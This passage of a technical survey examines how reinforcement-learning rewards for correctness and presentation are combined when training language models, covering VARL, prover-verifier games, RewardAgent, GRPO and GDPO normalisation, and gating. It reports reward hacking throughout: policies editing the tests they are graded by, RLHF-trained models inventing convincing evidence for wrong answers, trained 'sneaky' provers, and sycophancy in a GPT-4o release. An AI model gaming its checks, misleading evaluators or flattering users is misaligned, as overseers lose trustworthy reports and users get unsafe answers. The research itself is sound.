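VARL's discriminator measures how typical an answer is of the demonstrations, which are not preference data because nobody says which answer is better. If people usually write bug fixes without comments, VARL will favour uncommented fixes even if readers would like comments.

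For a feature $z$ that appears with frequency $\rho(z)$ in the demonstrations and $\pi(z)$ in the policy's answers, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories are ominous in tone and 50% of the policy's are. An ominous story then scores 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and any other story scores 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. The policy raises its score by writing fewer ominous stories until they make up 10% of its output, where both kinds score 0.5. An ordinary reward model lacks this mechanism, so if it scores ominous stories slightly higher, the policy can raise its score by writing only ominous stories.

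Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks, using different models with three to eight billion parameters. They compared it with the starting model, supervised training on the demonstrations, RLVR with only the verifier, and training with only the discriminator.

| Task | Verifier | Demonstrations | Result with VARL | Result with RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python | Unit tests | Human fixes | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% | Similar accuracy, much larger edits |
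| Writing stories | An LLM judge's preference | Stories from Reddit | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly higher win rate, narrower range of styles |
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles) | Tests that the policy can edit | Answers from OpenAI's o4-mini | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with about 1% cheating | Over 96% cheating |

The bug-fixing task fits the division between correctness and presentation best. Every model's prompt included an instruction not to rewrite the code from scratch, but the RLVR policy learned to do so anyway because the tests did not penalize it. VARL kept its edits about as small as the human ones. Supervised training and training with the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did little for accuracy, so the discriminator evidently provided information about style here but little about correctness.

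In the story task, by contrast, the "verifier" is itself a preference score, because Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite chooses between the policy's story and a human one. GPT-5.5 judged the final win rates using a different prompt. More than half of the RLVR policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% of the policy's stories were overwritten. VARL stayed closer to the human distribution on 15 such features, but its win rate was slightly lower.

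Countdown-Code asks the model to reach a target number by combining given integers, and lets it return a changed copy of the test file. Another model wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated. VARL's cheating rate rose briefly around the 30th training step and then fell to almost zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise edited tests as typical of the policy. Although the discriminator trained only on policy answers that had passed the verifier, its score still carried information about correctness. That was useful here because the verifier passed answers that had edited the tests.

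Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them mattered in this task. A cheating answer that the discriminator detects, with $D$ near 0, gets a total reward of about 1 if the rewards are added and about 0 if they are multiplied. In bug fixing, the two methods gave similar results.

The choice of $\phi$ also affects what the policy learns. When the discriminator saw whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's answers swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it Gemini-written summaries of plot, style and tone. They acknowledge that adversarial training can be unstable and that their engineering fixes reduced the problem without eliminating it. These fixes included adding old policy answers to the discriminator's training data and pausing the discriminator's updates whenever its accuracy reached 80%.

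### Wording that changes the substance

These methods all assume that presentation can be measured separately from content. Hedging, emphasis, omission and confidence are counterexamples, because they change both how an answer reads and what the reader concludes from it.

Suppose a user with a headache and a cold asks how much paracetamol she can take. Answer A says: "Take one or two 500 mg tablets. Wait at least four hours between doses, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so don't take one at the same time." Answer B is the same, except that it leaves out the last sentence.

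Every statement in B is true, and A gives the same dose, interval and limit. A fact checker that looks for contradictions gives both answers a score of 1. A rater asked only about concision and directness might give A 0.6 and B 0.8.

| Answer | Fact check | Presentation | Total | Advantage in a group of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the warning | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1 |
| B, without the warning | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1 |

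GRPO would make the warning less likely, even though the checker made no mistake and the rater answered the question she was asked. Matching on correctness doesn't prevent this. Both answers pass the check, but a user who follows B and also takes a cold remedy could exceed the safe dose.

If a rubric item required the warning and carried enough weight, A would score higher. The warning would then count as correctness, even though neither answer had changed. In practice, "presentation" covers whatever the correctness check leaves out. For code with thorough tests, that is mostly naming, layout and comments, but for medical advice it can include which risks to mention.

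Omission is the most obvious case, but an answer could also keep the warning and bury it in a parenthesis after three paragraphs on how the tablets work. A rater who likes directness may prefer "This mole is harmless" to "This mole is probably harmless", but the first sentence makes a stronger claim. A fact checker that reduces both sentences to the claim that the mole is harmless would give them the same verdict.

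A separate presentation score can still be useful despite this objection, because shorter sentences or a better order of steps often make an answer easier to read without changing what the reader will do. But a developer can't assume that a preference for one wording over another is harmless just because both answers passed a check.

### Persuasive errors

Presentation can also make a wrong answer look right. Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote a program. The evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Both groups earned more for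 correct judgements.

The experiments used three rewards. For the story task, one reward model was trained on human judgements of whether such arguments were correct, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. The programming reward depended on passing the two easiest unit tests, not on a preference score. The researchers chose those tests to imitate how their evaluators checked programs.

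| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, when the model chose a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

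Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended effect of standard RLHF. The evidence for that claim is now much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still raise its reward by arguing persuasively.

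Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preference experiment with the full stories, a newer Llama model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the stories for the policy and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They tested only this setting experimentally and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had truncated about a third of the prompts and capped answers at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

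The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human supervision. That fairly describes a hurried evaluator, but few developers would knowingly hide the story from both the policy and the reward model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in production systems.

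The human measurements are still evidence about presentation, because Wen and colleagues computed the last column of the table only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The story questions had two options, so the model defended the same wrong option both times and only the argument changed. Approval still rose by about 24 points. The argument influenced the evaluators even though they had been asked only about correctness and paid to judge it well.

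### Training for legibility

One response to these problems is to stop asking whether people like a presentation and instead test whether it helps them tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility. A style that makes correct and incorrect solutions equally convincing would fail this test, even if readers liked it.

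In a first experiment, a model was trained on grade-school maths and rewarded only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Unlike a maths answer checker, this verifier doesn't see the reference answer and has to judge the solution itself. Each round has two stages:

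1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince that verifier. In its "helpful" role it should produce correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role convincing wrong ones.

Let $V'$ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. The helpful prover's reward is

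$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The sneaky prover is trained with the roles of correct and wrong solutions reversed. Training the verifier on the sneaky solutions helps it catch the kinds of error it overlooked, so it is harder to fool in the next round.

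After several rounds, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's. But the prover reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the model trained on correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their reward may contribute to it, since a correct solution with a below-average verifier score gets −1, while a wrong one with $V' = 0.2$ gets only −0.2. They also tried giving the verifier's score as reward only when correctness matched the prover's role, but training went worse.

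The result also depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but not very legible.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, remove the conflict between correctness and legibility by splitting the prover in two. They train a solver for correctness and freeze it, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator is penalized if its final answer differs from the solver's. In effect, the verifier then compares candidate presentations that have the same final answer.

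| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit, because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They did not test legibility on people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. A reader might like those changes without checking the translations any better.

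Both studies rely on maths problems with known answers. These answers provide the labels for training the verifier, and content counts as preserved if the final answer matches. Advice has no single final answer to match. A translator that shortened answer A to answer B would drop the warning but keep the dose, the interval and the daily limit, so it would pass any faithfulness check that didn't specifically require the warning.

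## What happens when the two scores are added?

If a trainer simply adds a correctness score to a preference score, the score that varies more between answers has more influence on training, even if both have the same nominal weight. A sum can still work well when their scales are compatible, as in RewardAgent, which adds correctness checks to an ordinary reward model's score.

### RewardAgent

Peng and colleagues write the sum for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

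$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $A_x$ is the set of checks that apply to the prompt, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $\lambda$ and $w_i$ are weights. RewardAgent sets every weight to 1.0. Its preference score comes from ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters, and a language model runs the other parts:

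1. The router reads the prompt and a short description of each available check, then decides which checks apply. A history question should get the fact check, and a request for a 200-word summary of a battle should get both the fact check and the constraint check. A letter of condolence with no stated limits may get neither, which leaves only the preference score.
2. The fact check compares two answers instead of verifying every claim in each. The model finds the main point on which they contradict each other, writes a search query about it, collects evidence and scores both answers. For the two answers about Schrödinger's cat, it would only need to look up whether the experiment illustrates superposition or entanglement. The evidence can come from a web search or from the model's own memory.
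3. The constraint check extracts requirements such as a word limit and writes a Python function to test each one. If a function crashes, the model sees the error message and corrects the code. The score is the share of requirements that the answer meets.

Peng and colleagues tested how often each scorer ranked the better of two answers first. GPT-4o mini ran the router and the checks.

| Comparisons | ArmoRM alone | RewardAgent |
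|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, similar styles | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench chat, wrong answer has the richer style | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge questions) | 51.9% | 68.2% |
| Constraints, rejected answer breaks only one | 59.5% | 78.0% |
| Overall average | 56.5% | 72.5% |

The gain depended on the two checks, not merely on using a second model. When the researchers replaced the checks with a single overall score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 55.4%, about the same as ArmoRM alone. On the constraint comparisons, it fell from 75.5% to 58.8%.

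Using web search for the fact check lowered the overall average from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because the search returned irrelevant pages. The router also sometimes chose the wrong check, which mattered more when a weaker model ran the fact check. With Llama3-8B, accuracy on JudgeBench was 52.9%, and it rose to 73.1% when the researchers selected the right check by hand.

They then used the scores for training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reward model in the loop. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, DPO minimises

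$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to it. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The highest-scored answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one. For this experiment, open models ran the checks.

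| Test | Before DPO | Pairs from ArmoRM | Pairs from RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| MT-Bench (chat quality, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on the preference score alone lowered the model's trivia score by 3.2 points. Adding the checks prevented that loss but raised the original score by only half a point. Similarly, FLAME mainly avoided the damage that ordinary preference training did to factual accuracy. The gains on instructions and misconceptions were larger. The difference on MT-Bench is too small to show an effect on chat quality. When the preference pairs came from other models' answers instead of those of the model being trained, RewardAgent scored 5.8 on MT-Bench and ArmoRM scored 6.0.

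ArmoRM also measures more than presentation, since it ranked the right answer first in three quarters of the comparisons with similar styles. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of adding explicit checks to a general preference score that already partly measured correctness.

Peng and colleagues did not test the sum in online reinforcement learning, which they considered too resource-intensive. Their DPO training used only the highest- and lowest-scored of the eight answers, so the exact distances between scores didn't matter, but in GRPO those distances determine the advantages.

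### Effective weight

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt. Suppose also that a verifier scores their correctness as 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a reward model scores their presentation as 2, 5, 6 and 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Preference | Plain sum | Advantage from the plain sum | Sum after standardising each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct but plain | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.47 | 0.27 |
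| B, correct and polished | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 | 1.73 |
| C, wrong but polished | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| D, wrong and clumsy | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | −2.21 |

When the two scores are simply added, GRPO reinforces the polished wrong answer as strongly as the polished correct one, and makes the plain correct answer less likely. Both scores had a weight of 1, but the preference scores range over five points and the correctness scores over one.

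Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a general formula for this effect. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ among the answers to a prompt, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. The correlation between $R_i$ and the GRPO advantage $A$ is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \operatorname{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

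which reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$ if the rewards are uncorrelated. They are in the example, where the correlation is 0.50/2.12 = 0.24 for correctness and 2.06/2.12 = 0.97 for preference. Multiplying a reward by a weight $w_i$ multiplies its standard deviation too, so its effective weight is $w_i \sigma_i$. To give correctness as much influence as preference in this group, a trainer would have to multiply it by about 4.1.

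Standardising gives the two scores equal influence automatically by applying GRPO's normalisation to each score before adding them. The correctness scores become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the preference scores become −0.73, 0.73, 1.21 and −1.21. Answer A now ranks just above answer C, as the totals in the last column of the table show. The margin is small because equal influence doesn't give correctness priority, and A would still lose if the reward model preferred C strongly enough.

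How strong that preference must be depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If a share $q$ of the answers is right, the gap between right and wrong answers after standardising is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When half the answers are right, the gap between the correctness scores of right and wrong answers is 2, so a wrong answer must lead by more than two standard deviations in preference to overtake a right one. C's lead over A is 1.94, just short of that. When only one answer in eight is right, the gap is about 3. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative importance of correctness as an unintended side effect.

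### Plain sums in practice

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on developing the open models of that name, includes an early online test of a plain sum. The developers used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of a group average. They compared verifiable rewards alone with verifiable rewards plus a reward model's scores. The sum gave noisier results, and verifiable rewards alone did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GSM8K results depend only on final answers, so they don't show whether the explanations became easier to read.

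The failure is easier to see in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments, which scored content and presentation separately. One reward was BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and the other estimated how easy the text was to read. Neither was a general preference score. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B translating English into Japanese. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

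| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO with each reward standardised | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and the policy trained on their plain sum learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. When asked to translate an English passage into easily readable Japanese, it paraphrased the passage in English. The paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy. Before training, 14.7% of the same model's translations into Chinese were not in Chinese. Training on the plain sum raised that to 68.7%, while standardising each reward lowered it to 5.6%.

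Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language helped almost as much as standardising the rewards. With the penalty, the rate of such output fell to 1.2% for the plain sum and 0.6% for standardised rewards, and the win rates were 71.5% and 74.0% respectively. But developers can only add such a penalty once they know about the loophole, whereas standardising limited the damage without that knowledge.

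Fixed scales also worked. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation on older translation data, kept those values throughout training, and saw no reward hacking. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than rescaling each group separately. However, fixed values must be measured beforehand, and they become unreliable if new prompts produce a different spread of scores.

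The same researchers also combined the score from a general preference model with a reward for answers close in length to a reference text. This second reward conflicts with the preference model's tendency to score long answers higher. GRPO raised the preference score of a Qwen policy from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With standardised rewards, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, almost the same as before training. The researchers regard staying near the original model as the right outcome when two rewards conflict, though a developer who hoped for better answers might disagree.

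### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, an NVIDIA study, use the same standardisation and add a final step. GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, and computes an answer's advantage as follows:

1. For each reward $k$, compute the advantage $A_i^{(k)}$ of answer $i$ within its group, using the usual GRPO formula.
2. Add these with any chosen weights, $H_i = \sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}$.
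3. Subtract the average of $H$ over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The last step keeps the size of the updates stable as developers add more rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

The researchers developed GDPO mainly because GRPO loses information when it adds rewards. For example, if two answers are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1 and their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer has met both requirements instead of one. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. The difference remains after the batch step because that step divides both groups by the same number.

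The paper also overstates this benefit in one example. Three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one measure and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1 and GRPO gives all of them an advantage of zero. The researchers claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the standardised rewards cancel and GDPO also gives zero.

The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on calling software tools, competition maths and programming. The maths task had two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for one model from each of two tasks.

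| Task and policy | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Across three models and five maths benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It gave fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. On programming tasks with three rewards, pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, but GDPO gave fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile. The abstract's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO therefore holds better for the length limit than for correctness. In the table, AIME accuracy also ended below its starting value under both methods,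 so better normalisation reduced the accuracy lost to shorter answers but did not eliminate the loss.

Changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, which changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when they lowered the length weight to 0.25.

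Changing the length weight made little difference in GRPO, partly because GRPO standardises the combined rewards within each group. Suppose all the answers in a group are right and half are too long. At a length weight of 1 the rewards are 2 and 1, and at a weight of 0.25 they are 1.25 and 1. Standardising turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the weight has no effect on that group. GDPO avoids this problem by applying weights after standardising, but its results barely changed either. The researchers attribute this to length being much easier to improve than correctness. Both methods reached nearly full length scores within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

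None of these experiments used a preference model. Programs computed every reward, and length and format stood in for presentation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) comes closer by combining a Bradley–Terry preference reward with a checklist that tests whether the picture matches the request, although it trains an image generator. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse. Training on both with GDPO improved both scores, and the checklist score rose by more than the 6.8% gained from training on the checklist alone for the same number of steps.

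*Two is better than one* (2026) compares standardising the two scores before adding them with adding them and then standardising the sum, keeping the prompts, optimiser and random seeds the same. Qwen2.5-1.5B held its best accuracy through training when the scores were standardised first, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined when they were added first.

### Noise and dilution

Standardising discards information about how much the answers differ. If the reward model had given the four answers in the example nearly equal scores of 3.02, 3.05, 3.06 and 3.01, the plain sum would produce advantages of 0.97, 1.03, −0.95 and −1.05, which clearly separate right from wrong. After standardising, these preference scores are the same as in the original example, so a difference of 0.04 makes A and C nearly tie again.

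Such small differences may be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimated update for a prompt, and shows that this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal. The analysis covers GRPO's single total reward. GDPO normalizes each reward separately in a similar way, so a preference score that hardly varies can add a lot of noise even when the correctness score is informative.

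Adding more rewards also reduces the influence of each one. Ichihara and colleagues show that standardising $K$ uncorrelated rewards and adding them with equal weights gives each a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. The correlation for the correctness reward is therefore 0.71 with two rewards and 0.45 with five. They acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

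*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, reports four failed attempts with GDPO and its variants. It attributes the failure of the plain version, which had five rewards, to dilution. Another run was unstable, a third ran out of memory, and the fourth learned nothing in about 250 steps. None beat the project's existing method, in which correctness was decisive and other rewards counted only for correct answers. The logs fit the formula for dilution, but they come from one project and at least one failure had a technical cause, so they don't show that GDPO fails in general.

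Later normalisation methods address other parts of the problem. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards and can be applied at GDPO's batch step. There it multiplies all of GDPO's advantages by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. *CorrGRPO* claims only that the methods are compatible.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness scores are equal and drop out of the advantage, whether or not the two scores are standardised before they are added. The preference score alone then determines the update, and the policy learns to present wrong answers better. Gating prevents this by withholding the preference reward from answers that fail the check.

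### Adding a reward for user feedback

Adding a new reward can also weaken the ones already in use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages, typically warm or encouraging ones that close a conversation. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 while varying the weight for predicted hearts.

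| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart reactions come from a live test with a million prompts per version, and the helpfulness score comes from a reward model. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. Answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user typed gibberish.

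Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated in general, but training harder on one lowered the other. Two scores can agree on most ordinary answers and still disagree on the unusual answers that appear when a policy is optimised for one of them. The experiment shows how a modest extra weight can shift a model's behaviour, but it doesn't directly test a sum, because each reward had its own set of prompts and the weights balanced three training tasks.

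OpenAI had a similar problem with a public release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

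*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also directly encouraged sycophancy.

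The formula for effective weight shows how the first effect can happen even if nobody lowers the primary signal's weight. If that signal is the only reward, its correlation with the advantage is 1. Adding an uncorrelated reward with the same spread reduces the correlation to 0.71. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights or the method used to combine the signals, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reconstruct the training.

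The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update also included memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, but it is direct evidence from a developer that the balance between rewards mattered in a deployed model.

A user may give a thumbs-up because she likes the tone, finds the answer useful or is pleased that the model agreed with her, so these ratings did not measure presentation alone. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial and later called that decision wrong. It said that in future it would block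 a launch over such behaviour even if user trials went well.

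## What changes when correctness has priority?

When correctness has priority, good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer. A trainer can enforce this for every answer, by gating or ranking, or only on average across the policy's answers, by setting a minimum rate of correct answers. The designs differ most when every answer to a prompt fails the check, because some then reward the best-presented wrong answer.

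### Gating

A gate lets the preference score count only if the answer passes the check. The simplest version multiplies the two scores:

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\, s(x,y)$$

The gated reward is $c \cdot s$, where $c$ is the verifier's result, 0 or 1, and $s$ is the preference score. The four answers from the previous section, A to D, have correctness scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and preference scores of 2, 5, 6 and 1, so their gated rewards are 2, 5, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.12, 1.59, −0.86 and −0.86. The plain sum reinforced C, the polished wrong answer, as strongly as B, the polished right one, but the gate gives C the same negative advantage as D, the clumsy wrong answer.

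Multiplying makes the reward depend on where the preference scale has its zero, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry reward model. Subtracting 3 from all four preference scores would not change any predicted preference, but the gated rewards would become −1, 2, 0 and 0, and the plain right answer A would rank below both wrong ones. A safer formula is $R = c\,(1+s)$, with $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If A then scores 0.2 on preference and B scores 0.8, the rewards are 1.2, 1.8, 0 and 0, and A's advantage rises to 0.58.

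*StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason over images and text, uses a gate with a fixed reward for being right:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the required format, $R_{\text{right}}$ rewards a correct final answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ rewards reasoning steps that match a reference, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ rewards agreement between the last step and the stated answer. The gated score measures the reasoning rather than the presentation. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a right one earns at least 0.25.

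Some checks give partial credit, which calls for a softer gate. The project behind *What Broke & Why* has a correctness score $c$ between 0 and 1 and uses

$$R = c + c\,\sigma(c)\,a$$

where $a$ combines a reward for grounding with penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. The factor $c\,\sigma(c)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one. This gives correctness less than strict priority. A half-right answer with $a = 1$ earns 0.81, while a fully right one with $a = -0.3$ earns 0.78.

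Under GRPO with a strict correctness gate, the model learns about presentation only from prompts where at least two answers pass. If only one answer in a group of eight passes and its reward is positive, its advantage is +2.65 regardless of its presentation score. If all eight pass, presentation scores alone determine the update.

The closest test of a gated presentation signal is VARL, which multiplies the verifier's result by a score for how closely the output resembles human demonstrations. In bug fixing, however, adding the two scores worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the gate was necessary.

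### Ranking by correctness first

A trainer can also discard the preference scores and keep only the order they imply. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, do this with a method called reinforcement learning with relative rewards (RLRR). On tasks with a verifier, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers. The verifier checks each one, and a reward model ranks them in subgroups of four.
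2. The trainer sorts the answers by correctness first. Right answers are then sorted by length, in bins of 2,048 tokens, so that shorter ones come first. The reward model's order breaks the remaining ties.
3. An answer with rank $r$ out of $r_{\max}$ receives the reward

$$R = c + 0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r} - 1\right)$$

4. After computing the advantages, the trainer raises any advantage below −0.001 to −0.001 for right answers, and lowers any above 0.001 to 0.001 for wrong ones.

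The rank can add at most 0.1, so a wrong answer can never earn a higher reward than a right one. If the four example answers are similar in length, their order is B, A, C, D and their rewards are 1.10, 1.08, 0.03 and 0.00. Standard GRPO advantages would be 1.02 for B and 0.98 for A, so presentation hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers.

The last step, clipping, almost removes a penalty that relative scoring gives to some correct answers. If all eight answers are right, those ranked below average still get negative advantages, and GRPO makes them less likely.

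| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Average tokens | Accuracy, 8B model | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 10,050 | 61.6% | 7,871 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 53.4% | 6,943 | 62.9% | 6,567 |
| RLRR | 55.4% | 6,484 | 65.9% | 5,025 |

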